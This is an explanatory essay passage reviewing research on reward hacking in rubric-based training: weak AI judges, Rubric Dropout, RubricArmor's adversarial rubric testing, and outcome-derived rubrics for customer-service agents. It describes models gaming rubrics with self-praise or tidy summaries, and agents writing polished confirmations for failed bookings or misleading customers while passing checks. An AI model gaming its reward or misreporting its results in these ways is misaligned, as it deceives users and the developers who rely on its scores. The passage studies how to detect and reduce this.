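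Most of the 14 judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at finding errors, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right 91% of the time, which is less often than a judge that accepts everything (92.5%; own calculations).

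Jain and colleagues studied evaluation, not training, but their figures illustrate what could go wrong in training. If the reward were 1 for feedback the judge accepted and 0 otherwise, valid feedback would average 0.96 and invalid feedback 0.75, so training would at first favor valid feedback. But if the model found a kind of invalid feedback that the judge always accepted, that feedback would receive 1, and training would favor it over valid feedback (own calculation).

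Adding more judges helped only a little. A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. As with ensembles of reward models, a vote can't correct mistakes that most of the members share. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

Human labels helped more. Jain and colleagues used labeled feedback from five models to estimate how often each judge wrongly accepts or rejects feedback, then used those error rates to correct their estimate of how much of another model's feedback was valid. The largest error was 1.2 percentage points. This is useful for choosing between models, but training needs a verdict on each answer, and correcting an average doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are wrong.

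### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step, it removes a random part of each rubric, such as half of the criteria, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to the same question with the same reduced rubric, so they can still be compared fairly. A model that has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary then gets credit for being "well organized" only some of the time.

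Suppose one answer beats a rival by meeting a single criterion worth 10 points, and a second beats the same rival by meeting ten criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first and about 1.6 for the second (own calculation from the paper's formula). A model should therefore learn tricks that satisfy one important criterion more slowly than it learns broad improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

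The table gives Sonnet's scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. In science, Sonnet's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Results were less consistent for smaller models, and in medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, presumably because a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same trick. Each condition had only one run, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

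The table also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to train on the full rubric and keep the version of the model from the peak. That version would get 67.5% in science, well above the 57.4% that dropout averaged late in training. Dropout adds little if the developer can find the peak, which takes only an occasional check by a better judge. Dropout helps more when nobody knows when to stop training, but it can't supply a criterion that the rubric never contained.

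### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that looks for missing criteria in a rubric by trying to exploit it before training begins. An AI model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

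In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks until the system adds a criterion about the location. Every revision here has to catch a specific, confirmed failure, whereas people who revise criteria while grading may just be adapting to the answers they see.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers from existing benchmarks, which already labeled one answer in each pair as better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects, without writing an answer that had them. Asking a model to criticize its own rubric is therefore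 much less useful than making it write a bad answer that the rubric passes.

The researchers then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 questions, and GPT-4.1 judged the trained models. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the advantage was sometimes small. For Qwen3-4B, the win rate on one benchmark, adjusted for answer length, was 42.4% with RubricArmor and 41.7% with rubrics written directly from the question. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence of less reward hacking "indirect" because it rests on gains that remained after adjusting for length and style.

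The method can find a defect only if the attacking model exploits it and the quality judge recognizes it. If the judge mistakes a good answer for a bad one, the error can end up in the rubric. The health department could use the same method on its survey by asking someone to design a program that raises the score but makes people worse off.

### Deriving criteria from outcomes

Developers can avoid relying on a judge of quality if they can observe what happened. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this for AI agents that handle customer-service requests or shop online. An agent may write a polished confirmation even though the booking failed. The researchers had a model repeatedly rewrite a judge's rubric to make the judge's verdicts on records of past attempts match the known outcomes. They then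 froze the rubric and tested it on new tasks.

On the customer-service tasks, a judge with a generic rubric passed 17.3% of the failed attempts, and a judge with the new rubric passed 11.5%. This is a reduction of one third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. The difference amounts to only three attempts, and the judges' overall agreement with the outcomes did not differ by a statistically significant amount. On the shopping tasks, the new rubric ranked attempts somewhat better, but the generic one gave slightly more accurate scores.

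The idea seems better than this evidence for it. True outcomes can show that a criterion rewards polished language, while another AI judge might reward that language too. But Quinn and colleagues did not train an agent on the new rubric, so it could fit the outcomes of past attempts and still fail once an agent learned to satisfy it.

### What counted as the truth

Each study needed some standard for deciding when a score was wrong.

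| Study | What the researchers tested | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Rubric scores during training | Three stronger AI judges, with and without the rubric |
| Wang and colleagues | Rubric scores with a planted bonus | The same AI judge's scores without the bonus |
| Yang, Guo and colleagues | Rubric scores during training | A stronger AI judge using a rubric |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Generated rubrics and models trained on them | Labeled pairs for the rubrics, an AI judge for the models |
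| Jain and colleagues | AI judges of programming feedback | Labels from human experts |
| Quinn and colleagues | AI judges of agents | What the agent actually achieved |

When the standard is a stronger AI judge, the measured gap is between two proxies. It shows that the training score has diverged from a better-informed opinion, but both may be wrong in the same direction. The gap would understate the training score's error if all the judges missed the same dangerous medical mistake, and overstate it if the stronger judges disliked long answers more than patients do.

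Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with human experts, using about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails and has a maximum of 100. In medicine, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. This supports the claim that GPT-4o-mini was the weaker judge. But GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so there is little reason to assume that the panel was right when it disagreed with GPT-OSS-120B.

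The experts had also labeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against these rubrics. A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers but wrong about answers that training has shaped to score well with a judge. Because the experts applied individual criteria, their labels can't show whether the trained model's answers were worse overall.

A small study in which doctors compare answers from before and after training, without knowing which are which, could settle much of this. If the doctors shared the AI judges' 78% preference for the original model, 50 comparisons would almost certainly show a majority for it (own calculation). If they preferred the trained model, the supposed harm would look more like a difference in taste.

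Software checks can also help detect lost ability. Wang and colleagues tested their models on IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that software can verify. Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the bias toward self-praise. These scores are better evidence than another judge's opinion, though they cover only this kind of instruction.

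Outcomes can expose mistakes that people and AI judges share, as the death count did in the trial of heart drugs. For medical advice, checking outcomes would mean following patients to see whether they got the right treatment. But a record of outcomes can be incomplete too. The customer-service benchmark compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent could mislead a customer and still pass if the final database was correct.
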